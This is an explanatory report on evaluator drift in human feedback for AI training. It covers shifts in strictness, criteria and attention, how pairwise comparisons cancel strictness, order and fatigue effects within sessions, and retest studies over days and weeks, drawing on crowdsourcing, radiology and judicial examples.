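# Evaluator standards that drift within and across feedback sessions

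## What changes when an evaluator's standard changes

Evaluator drift is a lasting change in how a person judges outputs. In this report, an evaluator is anyone who scores, labels or compares outputs; other terms in the literature are rater, annotator and judge. For example, someone scores a chatbot's answer in March, then gives the same answer a lower score in May and continues to score lower after that because their standard has changed. Drift can develop over an afternoon or over a year. It matters to people who build AI systems because they use human judgements to both train and test those systems.

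Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer first fine-tunes a language model on sample answers. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would pick. Finally, the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Tests of models can also rely on human comparisons. For instance, Arena's *FAQ* explains how the public website turns visitors' votes into a ranking of AI models.

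*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that the usual method assumes a single stable probability that people prefer one answer to another for a given prompt. Each label is treated as a noisy draw from that probability, so the noise averages out with enough labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) accepts this as a reasonable approximation when evaluators agree on what they are judging, hold views that persist, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many labelling tasks plausibly meet these conditions, especially when one answer is clearly better.

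Changes in the evaluator do little harm to the average if they are independent of one another and centred on the stable target, but a shift that persists in one direction biases it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 20% of labels come from evaluators in a state that raises the chance of picking one kind of answer by 15 percentage points, the pooled preference moves by 3 points. A larger sample with the same mix makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. These figures are illustrative, not direct measurements of RLHF evaluators.

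### A model of one judgement

An evaluator's standard is the rule that the evaluator is in effect applying at a given moment. It consists of strictness and criteria. Strictness is how high or low the evaluator scores everything, whatever its features (educational measurement uses the word "severity"). Criteria are the features that the evaluator counts as good or bad, and the weight on each. Attention is a separate matter: it is how reliably the evaluator applies the standard, and when it falls, labels become more random. One equation holds all of this:

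score at time t = w(t) · f − c(t) + e(t)

Here f is the list of the output's features, w(t) is the list of weights at time t, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The term c(t) is strictness, and e(t) is random error with an average of zero and a spread that grows as attention falls.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, fitted an equation of nearly this form to the ratings that 63 researchers gave to research ideas on two occasions. The equation had a weight for each of eight qualities, such as originality and clarity. A term for the occasion measured any change in strictness, and further terms that let every weight differ between the occasions measured any change in criteria. A weighted sum is a simplification, since real evaluators may care about combinations of qualities. According to *Reward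 Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model's score should ideally approximate such a sum, although a preference label does not record which quality decided the choice.

Suppose answer A has 3 units of detail and 1 of brevity, while answer B has 1 of detail and 2 of brevity. The evaluator starts with weights of 0.8 on detail and 0.75 on brevity, and a strictness of 1. On average, A then scores 2.4 + 0.75 − 1 = 2.15, and B scores 0.8 + 1.5 − 1 = 1.30.

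| What changes | Average score of A | Average score of B | A minus B | Chance that A wins a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.15 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Strictness rises from 1 to 2 | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Weights become 0.4 on detail, 1.2 on brevity | 1.40 | 1.80 | −0.40 | 40% |
| Attention falls, doubling the spread of the error | 2.15 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 60% |

When the evaluator becomes stricter, both answers lose one point. If the evaluator accepts every answer that scores above 1, both pass at first but only A passes afterwards, though neither answer has changed. Uto's statistical model accounts for this by estimating each evaluator's strictness in each period. When the evaluator adopts new criteria, the ranking of the answers changes. When the evaluator loses attention, average scores stay the same but individual scores become less reliable.

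### Why a comparison cancels strictness

The Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that one output beats another when each has a hidden score:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 0.85 gives odds of about 2.3 to 1, or 70%. Only the gap matters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities. Developers commonly fit reward models this way, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

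To see what this does to drift, write down the scores that one evaluator gives to two answers at one moment:

score of A = w(t) · f(A) − c(t) + e(A)

score of B = w(t) · f(B) − c(t) + e(B)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

A minus B = w(t) · [f(A) − f(B)] + e(A) − e(B)

The evaluator picks A when this difference is positive. Strictness stood once in each line, with the same value, and it has gone. If the difference between the two errors follows the logistic curve, the chance that A wins is

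1 / (1 + exp(−w(t) · [f(A) − f(B)] / k(t)))

where k(t) is the spread of the error, equal to 1 at ordinary attention and larger when attention falls.

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone had the intuition that a judge who compares two handwriting samples in a generous mood will think a little better of both. Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, gave the mood its own term in the equation and showed that it cancels out when one judgment is subtracted from the other. Because the comparison task removes this term, the analyst need not know or assume anything about how strict the judges are. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, applies the result to exam scripts. A severe examiner and a lenient one can disagree about whether either script deserves the grade and still agree on which is better.

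Strictness cancels out only if the evaluator judges both answers at the same time and has to choose one. Suppose the evaluator in the table scores A on a strict day (1.15) and B on a lenient one (1.30). B scores higher, although the evaluator would not have preferred B on either day. Strictness also affects the result if the evaluator can answer "neither is good enough", because that option compares the answers with a standard rather than with each other.

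Votes on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, offer a large natural test because voters there can mark both answers as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean of 17.1%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). This matches what the algebra predicts for rising strictness. The evidence is imperfect, because the stronger model's share did fall in the first months, when votes were few, and we can't tell from a "both are bad" vote whether the voter had raised the bar or had begun to notice more flaws.

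A change in criteria does not cancel in the subtraction, because w(t) multiplies the difference between the answers, but it affects only pairs that differ in the relevant features. If two answers are equally long, a new dislike of length does not change the comparison between them. Andrich makes a related exception for a judge's particular taste for one item, which affects every comparison with that item. Bramley warns that judges may differ in severity but must share a conception of what makes a script better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions that a single number determines preference and that annotators have no effects of their own. Under these assumptions, drift in strictness alone does not harm a forced choice, but drift in criteria changes that single number from one month to the next.

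Lost attention also affects comparisons, because it increases k(t). A larger k(t) shrinks the gap and moves the chance of a win towards one half. In the table, A falls from 70% to 60%, and if the error spread doubled again, A would fall to 55%. It would never fall below 50%, because random error favours neither option. Comparisons alone cannot distinguish an evaluator whose error has doubled through lost attention from one who now cares half as much about every difference, because doubling the error and halving every weight have the same effect on the formula.

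### Scatter, drift and changed outputs

Labels vary even when the evaluator's standard stays the same. If A's true chance of winning is 70%, the number of wins in 100 independent comparisons has a standard deviation of about 4.6, so anything from 61 to 79 is unsurprising. This scatter goes in both directions and does not accumulate.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) provides a small example of both scatter and possible drift. Two annotators labelled items from research papers, with "annoying" as one of the available labels, and each was given 80 items a second time without being told. The first annotator kept the same label on 61 of them. Of the 19 changes, three were into "annoying" and four out of it, which is consistent with scatter, and the rest were between other labels. The second annotator kept the same label on 67 of the 80, but among items from 2026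 papers, this annotator's rate of "annoying" rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. High self-agreement on repeated items therefore does not rule out a shift in standard between batches.

Average scores can also move because the material being evaluated changes. The score depends on the product of weights and features, so it can move with f even when w and c stay the same. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an example from Chatbot Arena, where visitors' prompts shift over time. A model tuned for many languages may climb the ranking as non-English prompts become more common, even if no voter's standards change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, accordingly lists annotator drift separately from label noise and from distribution shift, in which a trained model starts to produce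 answers unlike those in its reward model's training data.

Having an evaluator re-score the same material separates changes in the evaluator from changes in the material. Li (2026) makes this argument in *Who Drifted* for AI models that act as judges. Changes in the product under test cannot affect a fixed set of items, so only a change in the judge can shift the distribution of their scores. The argument also applies to people, although they may remember an item. Chen and colleagues could fix the models but not the questions, since each visitor writes a new prompt. They therefore controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty and for the shape of the conversation, and a rise of 1.57 points a month remained.

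When nobody has re-judged old items, comparison with a fixed second judge can help show whether a standard has changed. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, studied 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2018 and 2025. The weight that reviewers put on complex general vocabulary fell from +0.142 to −0.015, while the papers came to use far more of it. Zheng compared these reviews with machine reviews of the same papers, which one family of models had produced with one prompt within three months of 2025. The weight in the machine reviews barely moved, from +0.080 to +0.082, which suggests that the fall came from the reviewers rather than the papers. This inference assumes that changes in the papers push both weights in the same direction. The result also describes a pool of reviewers, so newcomers with different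 criteria could have produced the fall without any single reviewer drifting.

### Mistake or revision

A change in an evaluator's standard is not necessarily for the worse, but sometimes it can be checked against a correct answer that doesn't depend on the evaluator. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) considers a system that passes some cases to a human expert. The correct label for an image stays the same over time, while the expert's chance of finding it changes. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The extra false alarms are mistakes whatever their cause, but specificity alone does not show whether the radiologists had become less attentive or more inclined to flag a case.

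Preferences between two chatbot answers often have no such key. An evaluator who concludes, after several hundred comparisons, that long answers bury the point has changed w(t) without any lapse in attention. Grading can itself cause such revisions, which researchers call criteria drift. Ghafouri and colleagues treat consistency over time as one mark of a genuine preference, and low consistency as a sign that the label may not reflect a preference at all. That test helps detect careless or arbitrary answers, but an evaluator who revises a standard after careful thought also fails it, at least when judgements from before and after the change are compared. Such a revision might be recognisable because judgements settle again afterwards and the evaluator, shown an old choice, would reject it and explain why.

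Fatigue can look like a deliberate change of standard rather than random error. A tired evaluator may skim, and skimming favours short answers. In the equation, this appears as a higher weight on brevity, just as it would if the evaluator had decided that shorter answers were better. Chen and colleagues note that mixing labels from different periods may help a developer who wants to track what users now want, and hurt one who is aiming at a fixed target.

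### The running example

One evaluator compares answers of type A with answers of type B in ten sessions, each a continuous sitting of 100 comparisons. All the answers come from the same fixed pool, and the evaluator must choose one in every comparison. A wins 70 of the 100 comparisons in each of sessions 1 to 6, and 40 in each of sessions 7 to 10.

Scatter is a poor explanation for the fall from 70 to 40, which is more than six standard deviations, and the outputs have not changed. Greater strictness would affect both outputs equally and cancel out, while lost attention alone would have moved A's figure towards 50 but not below it. The table's shift in weights from detail towards brevity reproduces both figures. This shift fits equally well whether the evaluator came to believe that detail was overrated or has skimmed since session 7.

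Type A leads type B by 580 wins to 420 over all ten sessions, but B leads by 240 to 160 over the last four. Which type should a learner prefer?

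## Changes within one labelling session

In the running example, the evaluator's choices changed between sessions. A standard can also change within a single session, in at least five ways. Evaluators improve with practice at the start and tire later. Each judgement may also depend on the one before it, because evaluators may roughly repeat their last score, compare an item with the one they just saw, or expect labels to alternate.

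| Mechanism | What it moves | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Attention, and strictness while the evaluator learns the range of items | Random error shrinks and scores settle |
| Fatigue | Attention, and sometimes strictness or criteria | Random error grows, and the evaluator may favour whatever takes least effort |
| Pull towards the previous label | Strictness, briefly | More lenient after a high score, stricter after a low one |
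| Contrast with the previous item | Strictness, briefly | Stricter after a good item, more lenient after a bad one |
| Expecting labels to alternate | Strictness, briefly | Away from the label just given |

Practice and fatigue count as drift because their effects last, at least until the evaluator takes a break. The other three change strictness for only an item or two. In a long random sequence they mostly add scatter, but they bias the scores of particular items if every evaluator sees the same sequence.

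A forced choice between two answers removes most of these short-lived changes, because the evaluator applies the same strictness to both. The evaluator can still lean towards one side of the screen. For example, an evaluator who has picked the left-hand answer four times running may expect the next winner to be on the right. If the developer puts A on a random side each time, this lean favours neither A nor B and only pulls A's win rate towards 50%.

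### Practice at the start

*Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (Toker, Sarne and Schler, 2024) reports 17 experiments in which a total of 1,640 annotators, recruited online, scored customer reviews from 1 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive). To measure change over a sitting, the researchers gave each person the reviews in a different random order, so the early reviews were no harder on average than the late ones. They treated the average score from a large group of annotators as the correct score for each review. The error on the first five reviews was 19% higher than on the last five, and it had not levelled off after 15 reviews.

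Some of that early error seems to come from annotators not yet knowing what the reviews are like. Annotators could give only whole numbers, so they could not match a fractional average exactly. Beyond that unavoidable error, they were off by an average of 0.58 points with no warm-up, 0.54 after scoring three random reviews, and 0.47 after scoring three specially selected ones. Both warm-ups gave the same amount of practice with the scale, so the gap between them probably reflects which reviews people saw. Annotators given the selected warm-up were already about as accurate on their first five reviews as the others were after 15.

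*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* gives weak evidence of the same settling in one person. Its first annotator labelled items in random order, and their rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth.

### Fatigue and lapses of attention

CIFAR-10H is a large set of human labels that can be used to track attention through a session. To collect the labels, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*) paid 2,571 crowd workers to sort small, blurry photographs into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. After some training, each worker labelled 200 images, 20 from each category, in about 15 minutes. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers removed the 14 workers who scored below 75% on these checks.

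Mou and colleagues used the raw data to compare each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images with their accuracy on the second 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers. Nine of them, or 0.35% of all workers, had passed the attention checks.

Chance alone would produce some falls of this size. Average accuracy was 94.9%, so consider a worker who is right 95% of the time throughout. The number correct in each 100-item half has a variance of 100 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75. The difference between the halves has twice that variance, or a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. A fall of more than 10 points would then happen to roughly one worker in 2,300, so one or two among 2,571 such workers would be unsurprising.

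Less accurate workers are more likely to show such a fall by chance. At a steady accuracy of 90%, about one worker in 150 would show one, and at 85% about one in 50. Even so, it would take around 480 workers at 85%, nearly a fifth of everyone who took part, to produce nine. Chance probably explains a few of the nine but not all of them.

Changes in individual workers' accuracy over the session are stronger evidence. One worker's accuracy dropped to about 15% around trials 100 to 120 and then returned to its earlier level. Chance can't explain such a drop in a worker with a steady accuracy near 95%, and other workers labelled the same images well. This worker still passed nine of the ten attention checks, because only one or two checks fall within a lapse of 20 trials. Another worker was nearly perfect for about 120 trials and then deteriorated sharply, but this worker passed only six of the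 ten checks, which counted as failing.

Mou and colleagues counted falls in accuracy but not rises. If underlying accuracy never changed, large rises would be as common as large falls, so counting rises would help show how many of the nine falls were due to chance, although practice would also cause some real rises. The analysis shows that severe lapses can happen within 15 minutes of easy work but are rare. It is weak evidence about what happens during an afternoon of comparing long chatbot answers.

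Tired evaluators may also change how readily they apply a label. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed 44,550 annotations of 3,000 tweets by 908 people in the United States. Each person judged 50 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled as hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled as offensive language, which in the model's terms means that the bar for applying each label rose.

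In these figures, the effect of any one tweet's position can't be separated from the effect of its content, because all 15 people who labelled a batch saw its tweets in the same random order. Averaging over many tweets helps, but there are only 3,000 of them, and the published standard errors treat all 44,550 labels as independent.

Suppose the share of people who flag a tweet varies between tweets with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The chance placement of tweets alone would then give the change in flagging from the first tweet to the fiftieth a standard error of roughly 1.9 points, compared with the 0.7 or so implied by the published figures. The fall for hate speech would be about 1.5 standard errors and the fall for offensive language about 2.4. The 30 points are an assumption, but the result is less secure than the published figures suggest.

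Beck and colleagues suggest that fatigue or boredom caused the declines. Two versions of their task allow a partial check, because people answered one question for all 50 tweets and then went through the same tweets again for the other question. Fatigue should make the decline steeper in the second pass. Hate speech labels followed this pattern, falling by about 6 points when that question came second and 1.5 when it came first. Offensive language labels did the opposite, falling by less than 1 point when their question came second and about 3 when it came first.

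Another possible sign of fatigue is that an evaluator starts repeating the same label. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) call this autopilot in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. They measured runs of identical labels from three students labelling tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last batches.

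Run length is a weak measure on its own, because it depends on how common each label is. Someone who labelled each tweet independently of the last, in the proportions of the final data set, would produce runs averaging about 1.6 tweets. An annotator who starts to use "neutral" more often will have longer runs without being less careful. The increase also built up over weeks of work, so it does not show what happens within one session.

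### The influence of the previous item

Pull, contrast and alternation all make a judgement depend on the one before it. Two extra terms in the model of one judgement can represent them:

score at time t = w · f − c + a · (previous score) − b · (quality of previous item) + e(t)

Here the previous score and the previous item's quality are measured as deviations from their averages. A positive a indicates a pull towards the previous score, a negative a indicates a tendency to alternate, and a positive b indicates contrast.

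*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) used existing data from paid online workers to test whether a worker's previous label influences the next one. The study predicted each label from the worker's previous label while controlling for a reference answer, usually from experts. If workers judge each item independently, the previous label should not improve the prediction.

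This method cannot fully separate pull from contrast. Good items usually get high scores, so the coefficient on the previous score reflects both. It is roughly a − r · b, where a is the pull, b is the contrast and r measures how closely scores follow quality. With a pull of 0.10, a contrast of 0.09 and r at 0.8, the coefficient would be about 0.03. A small coefficient may therefore mean that both effects are weak, or that two larger ones nearly cancel.

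On one task, the net effect was to pull each score toward the previous one. Workers used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well a machine translation kept the meaning of a Spanish news sentence. They rated sets of 100 translations, and at least 15 people rated each set. Among reliable workers, a score was 0.030 standard deviations higher when the previous score was one standard deviation higher. This effect weakened with practice, from 0.044 in the first third of a set to 0.015 in the last. Among workers rejected for poor quality, it was 0.192 and showed no such decline.

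The effect looks larger in the raw scores. Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations above those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. If each worker had seen a different random order, the effects would have tended to average out.

The size of the pull probably lies between the two estimates. The gap of 0.18 may be too high because it does not adjust for translation quality, and good translations may happen to sit next to each other in the twelve fixed sequences. The coefficient of 0.030 may be too low because it controls for the reference answer, which for this task was the average score of workers who had seen the same order. That average already contained any pull the workers shared, so controlling for it removes part of the effect.

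Toker and colleagues found a contrast effect instead. In some of their experiments, they fixed the opening reviews and compared separate groups of annotators. People who began with the three most positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and people who began with the two most negative gave higher ones. Average scores were almost identical on two recruitment websites. An extreme opening may set a reference point for the whole sitting, which differs from the effect of one ordinary translation on the next. These shifts could also last long enough to count as drift.

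An annotator described a similar contrast in interviews for Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*. The project's annotators rated texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). After several subjective texts in a row, this annotator felt they might have started to look for signs of objectivity, and so rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. If so, the run of texts changed which features the annotator looked for, as well as how strictly they rated.

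This is one person's recollection, and Gailit and colleagues did not measure the effect. Each annotator saw the texts in a separate random order, so the data would allow a proper test. They also cite Mathur and colleagues for sequence effects in ratings of emotion, but that evidence is weak. The coefficient was −0.03 for all workers, and −0.01 and no longer statistically significant for the reliable ones. Workers made six other ratings between one rating of an emotion and the next, which may have weakened any effect.

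The signs of alternation were clearest in tasks with only two possible labels. In one task, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in a second, which of two events happened earlier. Among workers who agreed with experts at least 60% of the time, the log-odds coefficients for the previous label were −0.169 and −0.567. A worker who would otherwise have an even chance of answering "true" therefore has a 46% chance after a previous "true" in the first task and a 36% chance in the second.

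One explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a random sequence should even out quickly. A worker who expects half the answers to be "true" finds a run of five "false" answers suspicious and leans towards "true" on the next item. Contrast could produce the same pattern, and Mathur and colleagues do not decide between the two.

Professionals who make consecutive decisions show the same tendency. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, and found that a decision in one direction made the opposite decision more likely next time. The umpire data are especially useful because pitch tracking lets researchers check each call against the correct one. Even with this check, contrast is hard to rule out as an explanation, since a clear strike may make the next pitch look worse.

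### Radiologists and parole judges

Radiologists judge images for hours at a time, and hospital records show that their decisions vary over the day. *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the specificity figures for 197 radiologists in the previous section. Specificity fell from 82.74% to 71.70% during the morning, returned to 81.39% between 2 and 4 in the afternoon, then dropped to 73.95% between 4 and 6. This looks more like tiring and recovering than one long decline.

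The time of day had no significant effect on how many cancers the radiologists found, or on a combined measure of their accuracy. If they had only become more willing to flag images, they should have found more cancers along with the extra false alarms, and if they had only become less attentive, they should have found fewer. Both changes together could explain the results, as could a change in detection too small for the study to pick up.

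The study used past records from reading workshops in which a third of the cases were malignant. Radiologists were not randomly assigned to reading times, so those who read at 11 may have differed from those who read at 8 in ways other than experience and specialist training, which the analysis adjusted for. Time of day is also an imperfect measure of time spent working.

Other radiology studies disagree about the size of the change and even its direction:

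- Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings of screening mammograms in Norway by their position in a batch. After adjustment for the time of day, the weekday and the individual radiologist, true and false positives were both less common later in a batch. That suggests a rising bar for flagging an image.
- RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* reports the opposite for the hour of the day: the odds of calling a patient back increased with every hour. The underlying study, as The Hospitalist describes it, covered 97,671 mammograms and 18 radiologists.
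- Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, found that suspicion scores on 35,004 prostate scans also rose during the day, but only by 0.005 points an hour. Over ten hours that is 0.05 points on a five-point scale.
- Huhtanen and colleagues, in a correction to their 2023 study of fracture reading, found no significant overall rise in errors on evening or night shifts, although trainees made more errors at night.

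Mou and colleagues also describe a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. The similarity between a trainee's draft and the version approved by a senior colleague tended to fall during the day but partly recovered around lunch. The fall may mean that, as the day went on, trainees made more mistakes or senior colleagues edited differently.

In all of these hospital records, patients seen at different hours may have differed. If a clinic scheduled its more worrying cases in the afternoon, its radiologists would judge more cases suspicious later in the day even if they never tired.

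The best-known study of fatigue in judges has the same weakness, but more severely. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. The share of favourable rulings started at about 65% after each break and fell almost to zero before the next one. Danziger and colleagues suggested that mentally tired judges fall back on the easier decision of refusing parole.

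Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected that the order of cases was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, tended to come last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account.

Glöckner (2016) then showed by simulation that sensible planning could produce part of the fall. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will hear mostly quick refusals at the end of a session. The size of the reported fall is another reason for doubt. At some 65 points, it is about six times the largest drop in the mammography study and more than ten times the changes that Beck and colleagues measured. The judges may well have become stricter as they tired, but because the cases weren't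 in random order, we can't tell from the records by how much.

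## Changes between sessions, over days and weeks

A break removes tiredness, but an evaluator may still come back with a different standard. To find out, researchers ask the same person to judge the same item twice, days or weeks apart. Any change in the score can have three parts:

second score − first score = common shift + personal shift + scatter

The common shift is a change that all the evaluators share, and a personal shift is a change in one evaluator's own standard. Any remaining change is scatter. Averaging over many people estimates the common shift, because personal shifts and scatter tend to cancel out. Distinguishing a personal shift from scatter requires several repeated items per person.

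### Scientists rating research ideas

Zhang and colleagues recruited their 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University. Twenty-one were faculty members, and the rest were postdocs, graduate students and research staff. Each person completed two surveys, a median of 23 days apart, and rated seven research ideas in each. A language model had written six of the ideas. The seventh, a "control" idea taken from a recent paper in the participant's field, was the same in both surveys.

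Participants did not know that an idea would repeat. The researchers shuffled the order and formatted the control like the AI-generated ideas so that it would not stand out. Participants scored every idea from 0 to 10 for overall quality and rated the eight separate qualities.

Retest agreement measures how closely a second judgement matches the first. A value of 1 means identical scores, and 0 means that one person's two scores were no more alike than two different people's. Agreement on the control's overall quality was 0.586, with a wide 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.76. On a similar measure, agreement was 0.60 for originality but only 0.28 for clarity.

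The control's average score rose by 0.44 points between the surveys (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01). None of the weights on the eight qualities changed significantly, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that the scientists' leniency had changed but their priorities had not. However, their equation used the same weights for all participants. If half of them had come to care more about originality and the other half less, the shared weight could have stayed the same.

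The study also tested what happens when an AI system learns from ratings collected at one time. For each participant, a language model generated 100 ideas, and an AI evaluator chose six of them for the first survey, using weights the researchers set by hand for each quality. Zhang and colleagues then fitted the evaluator to the first survey's ratings from 41 faculty members. The fitted evaluator predicted ratings of ideas not used in the fitting far better than one that weighted all the qualities equally. It chose six ideas from the same 100 for the second survey, and these scored 0.29 points higher on average than the first six.

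This modest gain might only mean that the participants had become more lenient. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on the control from their change on the AI ideas. For example, if someone's average for the AI ideas rose from 5.0 to 5.3 while their score for the unchanged control rose from 7.0 to 7.4, the corrected change would be 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Across all participants the corrected change was −0.156, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the gain had disappeared.

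### Does the Duke study show drift?

Zhang and colleagues describe the scientists' judgement as drifting, but their evidence for a common shift is weak. With no common shift at all, an average change of 0.44 or more in either direction would still turn up about one time in eight. They repeated the test with several rules for removing outliers, which produced four different results:

| Participants kept | Average rise of the control | p-value | Retest agreement |
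|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.44 | 0.121 | 0.586 |
| 62 | 0.31 | 0.226 | 0.671 |
| 60 | 0.48 | 0.036 | 0.718 |
| 59 | 0.41 | 0.064 | 0.738 |

Only one of the four results is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. All four show a rise, but they come from almost the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent samples would be.

The large changes within individuals are much better established. They had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, five times the average rise. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that their opinion had really changed. With this much variation, a study with one control per person would need around 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a common rise of 0.44 points.

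These individual changes could be shifts in a person's standards or random variation. Someone who gives the control a 5 and then an 8 may have become more lenient about everything, or may have read that idea more sympathetically the second time. One repeated idea per person is not enough to distinguish the two. Two surveys also cannot show that a change lasted, and a change must last to count as drift.

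Other repeated ratings from the same project give little support to a common rise. A separate group of 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas in both surveys, giving 168 pairs of scores. The average rose by only 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. Zhang and colleagues used this group to check whether practice with the survey raises scores by itself, but its ratings also provide a second measurement of the common shift. The interval includes both zero and 0.44, so the ratings are consistent with either no common rise or a rise of 0.44 points.

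The main group's AI ideas allow another check, because an average of 2.78 of each person's six ideas appeared in both surveys. Zhang and colleagues report that the ideas that appeared in only one survey scored 0.57 points higher in the second survey than in the first. These made up about 54% of the AI ideas, so they alone would raise the overall average by about 0.31 points, slightly more than the actual rise of 0.29. The repeated AI ideas must therefore have kept roughly the same average score.

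This arithmetic is rough because the overlap varied between people. The fitted evaluator may also have tended to keep ideas whose first scores happened to be high, and those scores would be likely to fall the second time. Still, if participants had become 0.44 points more lenient about everything, the scores of the repeated AI ideas should have risen too.

If the control's score rose for reasons of its own, subtracting that rise from the AI ideas' scores also removes some genuine improvement. The corrected change is also imprecise, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45 that includes both no gain and the full 0.29. The study therefore does not show that the gain was an illusion, but a gain of this size is too small to trust without a check on the evaluators, since an idea that had not changed gained more.

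Zhang and colleagues also looked for causes, but found no significant predictor of the control's score among its position in the survey, the quality of the ideas before it, the time of day, the number of days between surveys and the participant's seniority. They suggest that participants may have grown more familiar with the eight qualities, or that reading AI-generated ideas may have changed what they compared the control with. The design cannot separate these explanations from a real change in scientific opinion.

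### Labelling the same text two weeks later

People who label the same texts twice also often disagree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 online workers label 200 short texts and then label them again two weeks later. The texts were split evenly across four tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive or whether one sentence followed from another. Workers gave the same label 74.2% of the time, only slightly more often than they agreed with other workers (66.7%).

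Each worker repeated between 67.5% and 81.5% of their labels. An earlier study of hate speech by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), which used a comparable interval and the same recruitment website, found that workers repeated 74.5%.

Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so these figures probably overstate how inconsistent people are on ordinary material. Agreement also depends on the number of labels, since someone choosing at random would repeat 50% of their choices with two equally likely labels but 33% with three. The two tasks with three labels had the lowest retest agreement, at 69.2% and 72.6%, which may reflect the extra label as much as any difference in difficulty.

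An annotator whose standard does not drift may still repeat their own earlier labels only about 74% of the time. Suppose every text is somewhat ambiguous, and the annotator gives each one its more usual label 85% of the time. With two possible labels, the chance of giving a text the same label twice is 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%.

Retest agreement also ignores the direction of changes. If an annotator changes 26 labels out of 100, retest agreement is 74% whichever way the labels change. The annotator is as strict as before if 13 texts go from "offensive" to "not offensive" and 13 go the other way, but much less strict if all 26 go from "offensive" to "not offensive". A study of drift therefore also needs to report how common each label was on each date.

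Comparing different intervals can help separate drift from scatter, because drift has more time to build up over a longer gap while scatter stays the same. Abercrombie and colleagues found two earlier studies that made this comparison. Li and colleagues (2010) asked annotators to match words in a text with words in its translation, then repeated the task after a week, two weeks and a month. Consistency fell steadily as the interval grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found the same for ratings repeated after a few minutes to a few days.

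Drift would produce this pattern, but so would memory. An annotator who sees a sentence again after five minutes may remember the first answer and repeat it, which makes the annotator look more consistent than they are. Few people will remember their answer after a month. The decline in agreement may therefore be due to fading memory rather than drift, especially over the shorter intervals.

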